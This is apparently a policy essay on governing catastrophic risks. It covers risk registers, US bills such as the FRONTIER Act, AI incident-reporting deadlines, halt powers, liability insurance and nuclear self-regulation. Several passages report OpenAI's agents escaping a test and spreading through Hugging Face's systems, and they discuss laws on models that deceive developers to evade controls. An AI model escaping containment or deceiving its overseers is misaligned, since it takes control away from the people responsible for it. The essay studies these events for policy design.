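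The best arrangement probably depends on the function. Overlap between bodies helps establish facts, because independent groups can catch one another's errors, as the three asteroid centres do. A small group can agree on rules first and others can join later. Inspection is harder to duplicate, because inspectors need training, legal access and a reputation for keeping secrets, and few states would open the same laboratory or data centre to three rival teams. One inspectorate for each technology therefore makes more sense than a single global one for all technologies or several competing ones.

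Emergencies need the most centralized arrangement. If doctors suspect the release of an engineered pathogen, WHO handles the outbreak, the UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate whether a weapon was used, and the Security Council deals with the threat to peace. WHO has an agreement to support such an investigation, but governments still need to know in advance whom to call first.

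## What can national governments do?

A national government can raise taxes, send inspectors and prosecute people, but it divides this work among ministries, and some dangers are not clearly the responsibility of any of them. Even within a single country, then, officials may not know whom to call first. For example, perhaps no ministry has the job of preventing the escape of an engineered pathogen, although after an escape the health ministry would look after the patients, the police would search for whoever released it, and the science ministry might turn out to have funded the research.

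### Who owns the risk?

*Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) argues that individual departments will never manage extreme risks well on their own. Their staff are busy with daily work and see only part of a danger that spans several fields. Each department also thinks its own risks are important, so nobody compares them. Some risks come from the government itself, and few departments have the job of watching the others.

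COVID-19 was a "black elephant", a disaster that many experts had predicted and officials had ignored. New Zealand had planned for influenza, and its decision makers had not considered closing the border, which became one of their most effective measures.

Banks and other companies often divide responsibility for risk among the people who run the business, a central risk office and independent auditors. *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021) adapts this scheme for the British government. Eight small units inside departments would manage particular risks from day to day, including those from AI, biological weapons and extreme climate change. A Chief Risk Officer at the centre of government would assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for the plan to manage it. An institute outside government, with a staff of 13, would audit the system and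 advise the Chief Risk Officer.

Ord estimated that the scheme would cost £8.26 million a year, about half of which would pay for the first improvements. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from all natural hazards together. These are personal judgements, but the scheme would look cheap even if they were a hundred times too high.

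It is less certain that the scheme would work. Many banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the system had given them "a wholly misplaced sense of security", partly because risk officers lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. A Chief Risk Officer could have the same trouble with a minister who wants to attract AI companies. Ord saw this danger and wanted the officer to be very senior and to report to both the head of the civil service and a committee chaired by the head of the institute. Even so, the officer could demand a plan from a minister but could not stop a dangerous project.

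Britain took a step in this direction in 2022, when the government appointed a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of ministries. But most risks remained the responsibility of individual lead departments. The public inquiry into COVID-19 criticised that arrangement in 2024 and recommended an independent statutory body, similar to Ord's institute, to examine the country's preparations.

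### Separating the science from the decision

Whoever is responsible for a risk has to find out how large it is and then decide what to give up to reduce it. Iacobucci and Trebilcock (2022) call the first task risk assessment, which is mainly scientific, and the second risk management, which involves trade-offs between values. Scientists can estimate how likely a threat is and how much damage it would do, but they have no special authority to decide how many school closures or lost jobs are acceptable to avert it. Iacobucci and Trebilcock found that Canada's response to COVID-19 did not draw on enough disciplines, which risked giving too little weight to harms outside public health.

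Having scientists assess a threat and politicians decide the response takes time if the scientists have to report to the politicians during an emergency. Politicians can avoid this delay by choosing the threshold for action beforehand. Technical staff then judge only whether an event has crossed it, as officers at the tsunami centre in Hawaii do.

Risk assessment is also not fully separate from risk management, because somebody has to choose which dangers to assess. Britain publishes a version of its classified risk assessment as the National Risk Register. Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon of Cambridge University, whose findings Ord reprinted, criticised the government for leaving out low-probability and emerging risks and for describing dangers according to what seemed reasonable to plan for, which let a management decision shape the assessment. In the last register before COVID-19, the estimated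 toll of a new infectious disease was up to 100 deaths. The government added volcanic ash to the assessment only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although there was evidence of a similar danger from the 1700s.

Officials have improved the register since then. The 2023 edition lists 89 risks and discloses much more of the classified assessment, but its scales still suit ordinary emergencies better than global catastrophes. It looks at most five years ahead, and its lowest category of likelihood covers everything below 0.2 per cent. Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, spread evenly over a century, gives a chance of about 0.17 per cent in any five years, so even his alarming estimate would fall into the lowest category. The highest category for deaths begins at about 1,000, so a flood that killed 2,000 people would get the same score as a pandemic that killed half the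 population.

Boyd and Wilson report that New Zealand kept its register of 42 risks secret. They accept that a government should withhold details that would help an attacker, but think the public needs to know that officials recognise a danger and have a plan for it. A secret register also prevents outside experts from pointing out what is missing.

### The American law of 2022

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence bill. The act covers events that could seriously set back human civilisation worldwide, and it lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. It required the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, to coordinate an assessment of these risks within a year and another every ten years.

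RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published the first assessment in October 2024. It chose AI as the emerging technology and examined it alongside the five other hazards. It concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade, largely because of human activity. The evidence was much better for asteroids and volcanoes than for AI.

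A ten-year interval suits hazards such as supervolcanoes, whose frequency hardly changes in that time, but it is far too long for AI. ChatGPT had been out for less than a month when Congress passed the act, and by the time RAND published its report, companies had released several generations of more capable models.

The act also called for a strategy to keep people alive after a catastrophe that disables much of the government and infrastructure, and for an exercise to test it. There is little sign of either, and the strategy does not appear to be public. The act made one department responsible for describing the risks but gave no one new powers to reduce them. In 2025 President Trump moved more responsibility for disasters to the states, talked of phasing out FEMA and ordered a new national risk register, which does not appear to be public either.

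### Four legal tools

Governments have four main legal tools for controlling a dangerous activity. From weakest to strongest, they are disclosure, incident reporting, licensing, and halt authority, which is the power to order the activity stopped.

A disclosure rule requires a company to tell officials or the public what it is doing. Since the 1970s, anyone who tries to modify the weather in the United States has had to notify a federal agency, usually at least ten days beforehand. Such a rule costs little, and officials can apply it without evidence of danger. But officials learn only what the company tells them, so they need a few experts who can recognise a misleading answer.

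Incident reporting also requires a company to tell officials when something goes wrong. The law has to define an incident precisely enough for a tired engineer on a night shift to recognise one. The agency needs people on duty to take the call, and analysts who can connect the report with those from other companies.

Licensing reverses the burden of proof, because nobody may start an activity until officials are satisfied that it is safe enough. American laboratories must register before they work with anthrax and other listed agents, and the government screens their staff and inspects their buildings. Licensing can require a large staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, employs well over 2,000 people and keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Licensing also requires an agreed standard of safety, which engineers have for reactors but not yet for advanced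 AI. The cost of obtaining a licence can protect established companies from new competitors.

Halt authority is the only one of the four that can stop an event already under way, and how quickly it is used depends heavily on how much evidence the law or the agency requires. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. It could do this without waiting for an accident or a hearing. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The US aviation regulator could have grounded the model at once, but it wanted data linking the crashes and waited until 13 March. By then China, the European Union and many others had grounded it.

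An agency that can order a halt but lacks the weaker tools will seldom know when to order one. It also needs its own technical staff to judge a company's explanation. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models, but in June 2026 Congress had not yet established it in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bill to do so and authorise its funding.

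### Are the reporting deadlines short enough?

Three sets of rules set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
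| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duties apply since August 2025; the EU can enforce them since August 2026 |

The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Signatories agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. The deadline is longer for a death than for a power cut, probably because it can take longer to establish that the model contributed to a death.

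California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour reporting deadlines are too long for an event that unfolds in hours. A threat that doubles every three days, as COVID-19 did in Europe, grows 32-fold in 15 days and twofold in 72 hours. One that doubles every hour could in theory grow almost 17 million-fold in 24 hours, so it would be over before the first report was due. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in about a day.

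After declaring an emergency, operators of American nuclear plants must inform state and local authorities within 15 minutes and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour. They don't have to explain the cause in that first call. Governments could set a similar rule for AI companies, which would call immediately to report only what has happened and send a full report some days later. Early calls will often be wrong, and they take staff away from the emergency, so the rule would have to cover only a few kinds of event.

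A shorter reporting deadline does not help if the company has not recognised the incident. OpenAI's staff took almost two months to connect the first signs with the attack. The 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO of an outbreak has the same weakness.

The definition of a reportable incident matters just as much. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the July attack. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. These narrow terms help explain why California decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

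Late reports also weaken cooperation between countries. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But the US government cannot warn China within hours about an incident that a company can wait two weeks to report to California.

Someone must have the power to act on a report once it arrives. California's emergency office receives reports under SB 53, but the law gives it no power to stop a model. The European Commission can require a company to restrict a general-purpose model in the EU or withdraw it from the market. That power is meant for products, so it would be of little use against agents that escape from a test inside a company in California.

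### Who could order an AI company to stop?

In the second half of 2026, Congress had two competing drafts of a national law, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a third approach.

The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill's strictest duties would fall on the largest developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies would have to publish their safety plans, report incidents and hire auditors licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. A summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026) lists loss of control as a critical safety incident in itself, without mentioning injury, so the July attack would probably have qualified.

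According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, the FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft uses similar figures for the harm but would make it harder to stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend one, and it would have to ask a federal court for an order and prove that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

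Six weeks later, Amodei proposed much stronger powers. Companies would assess the risks of a leading model when they began training it or using it internally, and a government agency or testers it licensed would examine the model. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that officials could block both a model's release and its training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do. An agency could also hold back a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards, even if nobody could point to an imminent disaster.

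| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) | Amodei's outline (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | Commerce Secretary | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A government agency |
| Grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three causes | Capability without matching safeguards |
| Who checks the company | Licensed auditors | Registered evaluators without a licence | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company |
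| State laws on advanced AI | Largely overridden | Largely overridden | Mostly free to go further |

If officials must prove that a fast-moving catastrophe is imminent before they can act, they may have little time left when they start collecting evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators who found an imminent risk would have up to 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to prepare a case. American judges can issue temporary orders within a day, but only if the government can already explain the danger. This procedure might prevent the release of a finished model, but it would probably come too late to stop one that was already copying itself.

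Amodei's standard could apply earlier because testers can measure a capability before anybody is in danger. It would also be easier to abuse, since an agency could stop a company that had harmed nobody. Parekh reports that Amodei therefore wants a defined administrative process, to avoid what he calls arbitrary and secretive decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's order at Peach Bottom offers a possible model for a compromise between Amodei's approach and Anthropic's draft. An agency could stop the work at once, and the company could challenge the order afterwards.

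### A compulsory wait

Amodei proposes a "speed limit" on AI development. After training a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors without human guidance, and progress might become too fast for anyone to check.

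A fixed wait is a form of pre-authorised action. Completing a model would start the wait automatically, so officials would not need to prove a danger or hold a meeting. They would still have to decide what counts as significantly more capable, and a company might delay declaring that a model was finished. Checking compliance would be harder still, because the company would already have the model on its own computers. An inspector outside the building could hardly tell whether staff were using it to find security flaws, which Amodei would presumably allow, or to design its successor. The proposal therefore depends on the evaluators inside the company.

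The wait would also have a real downside. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling even six weeks a "very substantial" delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. That is far shorter than 60 to 90 days, which shows why Amodei wants a law that binds all the leading companies.

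It is hard to tell whether 90 days would be enough. Evaluators would have time for ordinary tests, but might be slow to understand an unexpected problem, as OpenAI's staff were. A waiting period would be most useful if it ended only once the company had passed certain tests. If it ended on a fixed date, evaluators who found a problem on day 89 would need some other power to stop the company from proceeding on day 91.

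### Too weak, or written for the industry?

Critics attacked Anthropic's leaked draft bill mainly for being weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The companies could also pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Licensing, as in the FRONTIER Act, would not remove this incentive, but an evaluator that ignored problems could lose its licence.

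The court procedure drew even stronger objections. A judge would have to decide without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complains that the judge would not also be told to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Under the earlier rule for acting on an alarm, both harms should count. Calvin's complaint is slightly unfair, because the department would already have had to prove a catastrophic risk. But an instruction to consider both harms would be easy to add.

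Calvin also thinks the draft would make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Rep. Obernolte's office says a uniform national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules. A single standard would be simpler for companies, but if it proved too weak, no state could correct it and Congress would have to pass another law.

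Anthropic stood by most of the draft. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim also found some parts better than the FRONTIER Act, including the rules on company security and on AI systems that escape their developer's control. He suspects that Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a hostile administration. If so, the company's preference for a court is understandable, but a bill can limit political abuse without making urgent action so difficult.

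Amodei's November essay partly answers these criticisms. He now wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and does not think compliance alone should shield companies from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers the best practices Anthropic wants rivals to copy "woefully inadequate". Anthropic has yet to show that its revised draft bill will contain the stronger powers.

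Other critics fear that Amodei's rules would favour the industry too much. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, for instance by keeping out their competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made a related objection to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. He asked whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei was winning the race he was offering to slow.

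In that first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had called for regulation even when this brought accusations of regulatory capture. His November rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would not have to pay to comply. The compulsory wait would hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up. These parts of the plan do not look like protection for Anthropic. The accusation is more plausible for the October draft, which would let companies choose and pay evaluators who need no licence. Amodei also wants stricter export controls on China, and whatever their merits for safety, these would hold back foreign competitors.

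None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the act, wanted to add rules on containing models. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but President Trump can still veto what they pass. Even if the FRONTIER Act became law in the spring of 2027, the new under secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, so licensed auditors would be unlikely to start work before the autumn.

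## What can companies, insurers and scientists do?

Liability law already applies while Congress debates its AI bills. Anyone who harms others may have to compensate them, so companies have a financial reason to be careful even where no regulator oversees them. That reason weakens as the possible damage grows, and it disappears for the worst catastrophes.

### Where liability stops

Suppose a company spends x on safety, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would cause a loss L, society is best off when the company chooses the x that minimises

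x + p(x) × L

A company that would have to pay for the whole loss faces the same sum, so self-interest leads it to the right amount of care. But no company can pay out more than its assets, A. In practice it minimises

x + p(x) × A

Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) used a model to show that such companies take too little care and take up dangerous activities they should avoid. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

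A company worth $10 billion that could cause $1 trillion in damage would pay for at most 1 per cent of it. Suppose a safety measure costing $50 million a year would lower the annual chance of such an accident by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent $1 billion in expected damage each year, twenty times its cost. But it would reduce the company's own expected losses by only $10 million a year, so a company that considers only those losses would not pay for it. Such a company would stop spending on safety once another dollar prevented less than $100 of expected damage.

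The problem is smaller if companies are liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take proper care. A company that takes proper care then escapes liability entirely, which is a bigger reward than a slightly lower chance of having to pay. But negligence can be hard to prove. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England because of badly maintained drains. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, report that prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent. The government, farmers and consumers bore the costs.

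Victims may also live in a different country from the company that harmed them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked the mayor to a bribery scandal. Even with one victim and one false statement, it was hard to say which court should hear the case and which country's law applied.

Liability works best for damage a company can afford to pay for, such as the harm alleged in California's suit against OpenAI. After an existential catastrophe, there would be no court and nobody to compensate. The people running the company responsible would be among the victims, which ought to deter them more than any lawsuit, but only if they believe the danger is real.

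### Paying for the risk in advance

A government can require companies to buy liability insurance before they start a dangerous activity. If the chance of a $1 trillion accident is 1 in 1,000 a year, an insurer has to charge at least $1 billion a year to break even. A company that cannot afford the premium has to give up the activity. A safety measure that halves the chance of an accident also halves the break-even premium, provided the insurer can see that the company has adopted it.

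If the insurer can't see how careful a company is, compulsory insurance can make the company less careful. Shavell describes a utility with $200 million in assets. Without insurance, it has that much to lose, so it may pay for extra inspections and better staff training. If the law makes it buy a $1 billion policy and training doesn't affect the premium, the insurer bears the loss and the utility has little reason to pay for the training. An insurer can easily check whether a company has installed equipment, but not how people use it. For example, a yearly questionnaire might well not have revealed that OpenAI had left its monitoring off before the Hugging Face attack.

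Governments could instead require companies to own a minimum amount of assets. But in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that such requirements can exclude small firms that ought to be allowed to operate. A chemical firm might be able to pay $100,000 a year for the risk it creates without owning the millions that an accident would cost.

Farquhar and colleagues propose putting a price on the risk from dangerous pathogen research. They started from the dispute over H5N1 bird flu. The US government had commissioned a study that quantified the risks of such experiments but described the benefits only in words, so officials could not compare the two. Risk experts would instead estimate only the risk, convert it into money and add it to the cost of the research. For example, an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that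 would cost $10 trillion would have $10 million added to its price. The funder would then decide, as with any other grant, whether the science is worth the money.

Insurers could set the price if the law made laboratories liable for accidents without proof of negligence and required them to buy cover. Insurers have a reason to estimate the risk accurately because they lose money when they get it wrong. Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and collect a charge. Laboratories and politicians might put pressure on that body, but its charge could also cover deliberate misuse. If terrorists used a published method, a court would struggle to decide which laboratory was liable, but a charge collected beforehand would not depend on a court's decision.

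Higher premiums after an accident would encourage laboratories to hide accidents and near misses. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases, although a careless laboratory might then pay no more than a careful one. A more serious weakness is that the price depends on a tiny probability nobody can measure. If the true chance in the example is one in ten thousand, the right price is $1 billion instead of $10 million. Pricing the risk also does not stop a funder who is willing to pay.

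No insurer could pay for a global pandemic, so Farquhar and colleagues propose capping laboratories' liability and leaving the most extreme risks to regulators.

### How nuclear operators share the bill

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has limited what owners of nuclear plants in the United States have to pay for damage to the public. In return, the owners accept liability for that damage and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current amounts.

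| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Shared payment | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million each | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No set amount |

The limit is about $16.3 billion. Private insurance cost the average site about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

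So far, the system has handled only small claims. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and paid about $71 million in total for claims and legal costs. No accident has required the shared payment. The Fukushima accident of 2011, by contrast, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

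Critics call the limit a subsidy, because owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims can count on the money and may get it sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. But collecting the full shared payment would take more than six years, because no owner has to contribute more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor. Farquhar and colleagues add that owners do not have to set the money aside in advance, so a major accident would leave the whole industry with a large bill at once.

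Sharing the bill also gives reactor owners a reason to care how well other operators do their jobs. The owner of a reactor in Texas could owe $158 million for an accident in Ohio.

### Insurers and AI

AI companies have no comparable system, and many insurers are withdrawing AI cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state regulators approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. Specialist policies cover $50 million at most. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which would pay for 0.03 per cent of a trillion-dollar loss.

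The insurers' caution is understandable. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk. The three failed tests concern the largest possible loss, how often losses occur, and how much insurers can find out about their customers. Thousands of customers may also rely on the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

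CSIS worries mainly that businesses will be slow to adopt AI that they can't insure. Its proposals include a national database of AI incidents and, later, a federal scheme like Price-Anderson for the largest losses. A hospital may give up an AI system it can't insure, but a lack of insurance does little to restrain the companies that build the most advanced models, because they can legally train new ones without it.

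Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examined when insurance makes an industry safer. Insured companies have less reason to be careful, so insurers reduce harm only if their inspections, conditions and prices more than make up for this. Trout thinks insurers are most likely to succeed with catastrophes that hurt bystanders. Customers can punish a company whose product injures them by buying from someone else, but bystanders cannot, so the company probably took too little care even before it was insured.

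Leading AI companies seem to fit this description. They are competing for a huge market, their rivals benefit from safety research without paying for it, and young companies tend to neglect rare disasters. Trout recommends a law requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The law would bar companies from relying on a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because such a subsidiary would have little power to constrain the parent. Trout now works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

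Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes companies safer. Experience with cyberattack insurance gives some support to their view. After some attacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the legal risk, but the customer learned less about how to prevent the next attack.

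Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, concedes that this happened and wants clearer liability and disclosure rules to prevent it. But Trout points out that cyber insurers have since begun to scan customers' systems continuously, and that insurers have priced rare disasters well with little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved much more accurate than a government report's estimate of one per 20,000 years.

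That result is impressive, but reactors changed slowly, whereas an AI company may replace its best model within months. Nuclear insurers also risked only a capped amount, so their success is weak evidence that insurers can price a disaster with uncapped losses. Trout's more modest argument is stronger, that a premium that rises with the scale of a company's activity would make racing ahead more expensive even if insurers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one.

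### Operators who inspect one another

The Three Mile Island accident damaged the reputation of every nuclear operator in the United States, and a second accident anywhere might have ended the industry. In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation.

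The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill. It found that teams of about 20 people inspected each site every two years and spent two weeks there. A third of the team worked for INPO permanently, and the rest came on loan from other operators, so they knew the work and could take good ideas back to their own sites. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and announced every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 meant the site was shut down.

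The operators also had money at stake. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers damage to the plants themselves, could see INPO's grades and charged sites with better grades less. An operator that left INPO would probably have lost this cover, and federal rules require each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of it. Ellis, who led INPO, also credits the shared crisis, a strong leader from within the industry and an ultimatum that made membership compulsory.

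INPO still needed the government. Its inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in December 1984, but the owner's response did not satisfy them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. Peer pressure became much more effective once the plant could not operate. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

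Investment banks had no such backing when the SEC let the largest of them assess their own risks under a voluntary programme in 2004. These banks badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

American nuclear plants became more reliable after 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Trends in Nuclear Plant Performance* shows that the average number of unplanned reactor shutdowns fell nearly tenfold between 1985 and 2007. This is a reasonable measure of safety, because sudden shutdowns strain the equipment and can lead to an accident. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) also studied the lower risk of unplanned outages after Three Mile Island. But nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The Commission credits its own stricter rules, and operators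 also earn more when their plants run without interruption.

The system's limits became clear in 2002 at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had a near miss in 1977. Over several years, leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by the US government's auditors, calls this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. Neither the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors nor INPO's had prevented it, and the commission had let the plant postpone shutting down for an inspection. In a confidential report that reached the press, INPO blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might be doing the same, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

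INPO keeps its grades secret, which makes operators more candid but prevents outsiders from checking its work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also asked whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays them.

Chemical companies had a weaker version called Responsible Care. *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* (Tuck School of Business) summarises research by Andrew King, who found that the programme did not make its members improve but did protect their share prices when another chemical company had an accident. Investors seem to have felt safer although little had changed. King's later work, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), was more favourable, linking membership to management systems that reduce toxic waste.

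Like nuclear operators, the leading AI companies are few, and a disaster at one would hurt them all. But most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing a visiting engineer how they ran a plant. An AI company that let a rival's engineers inspect it would reveal its most valuable secrets. Independent inspectors could reduce that problem, but no American regulator can yet back them up as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed INPO. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded in 2023, shares safety research but does not inspect its members.

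### When scientists hold back

Scientists sometimes agree not to do an experiment. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might spread disease. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They decided that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the estimated danger, but the most dangerous experiments should wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded.

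Researchers appear to have respected the pause. Few laboratories could do the work, hardly anyone was making money from it yet, and most scientists depended on public grants. The pause also delayed work by only about seven months and ended with a clear procedure for starting again. The danger turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and officials later relaxed the rules.

Later attempts went less smoothly. In January 2012, flu researchers paused their work on more transmissible H5N1 for what they said would be 60 days. The pause lasted a year, but the dispute over the research continued. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some of these experiments, but it could not stop privately funded ones. Scientific journals also did little to block risky work. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 127 life sciences journals, none of which reported ever rejecting a paper on security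 grounds.

One person can also break a consensus. At a summit in 2015, scientists called it irresponsible to create gene-edited babies before knowing it was safe. Three years later, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A court later sent him to prison, but punishing someone who had released a self-spreading organism would not stop it from spreading.

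The current call not to create mirror bacteria concerns such an organism. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things use only one form of each. Nearly all proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

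In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to build mirror cells, described this danger in the journal *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt. They thought building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade.

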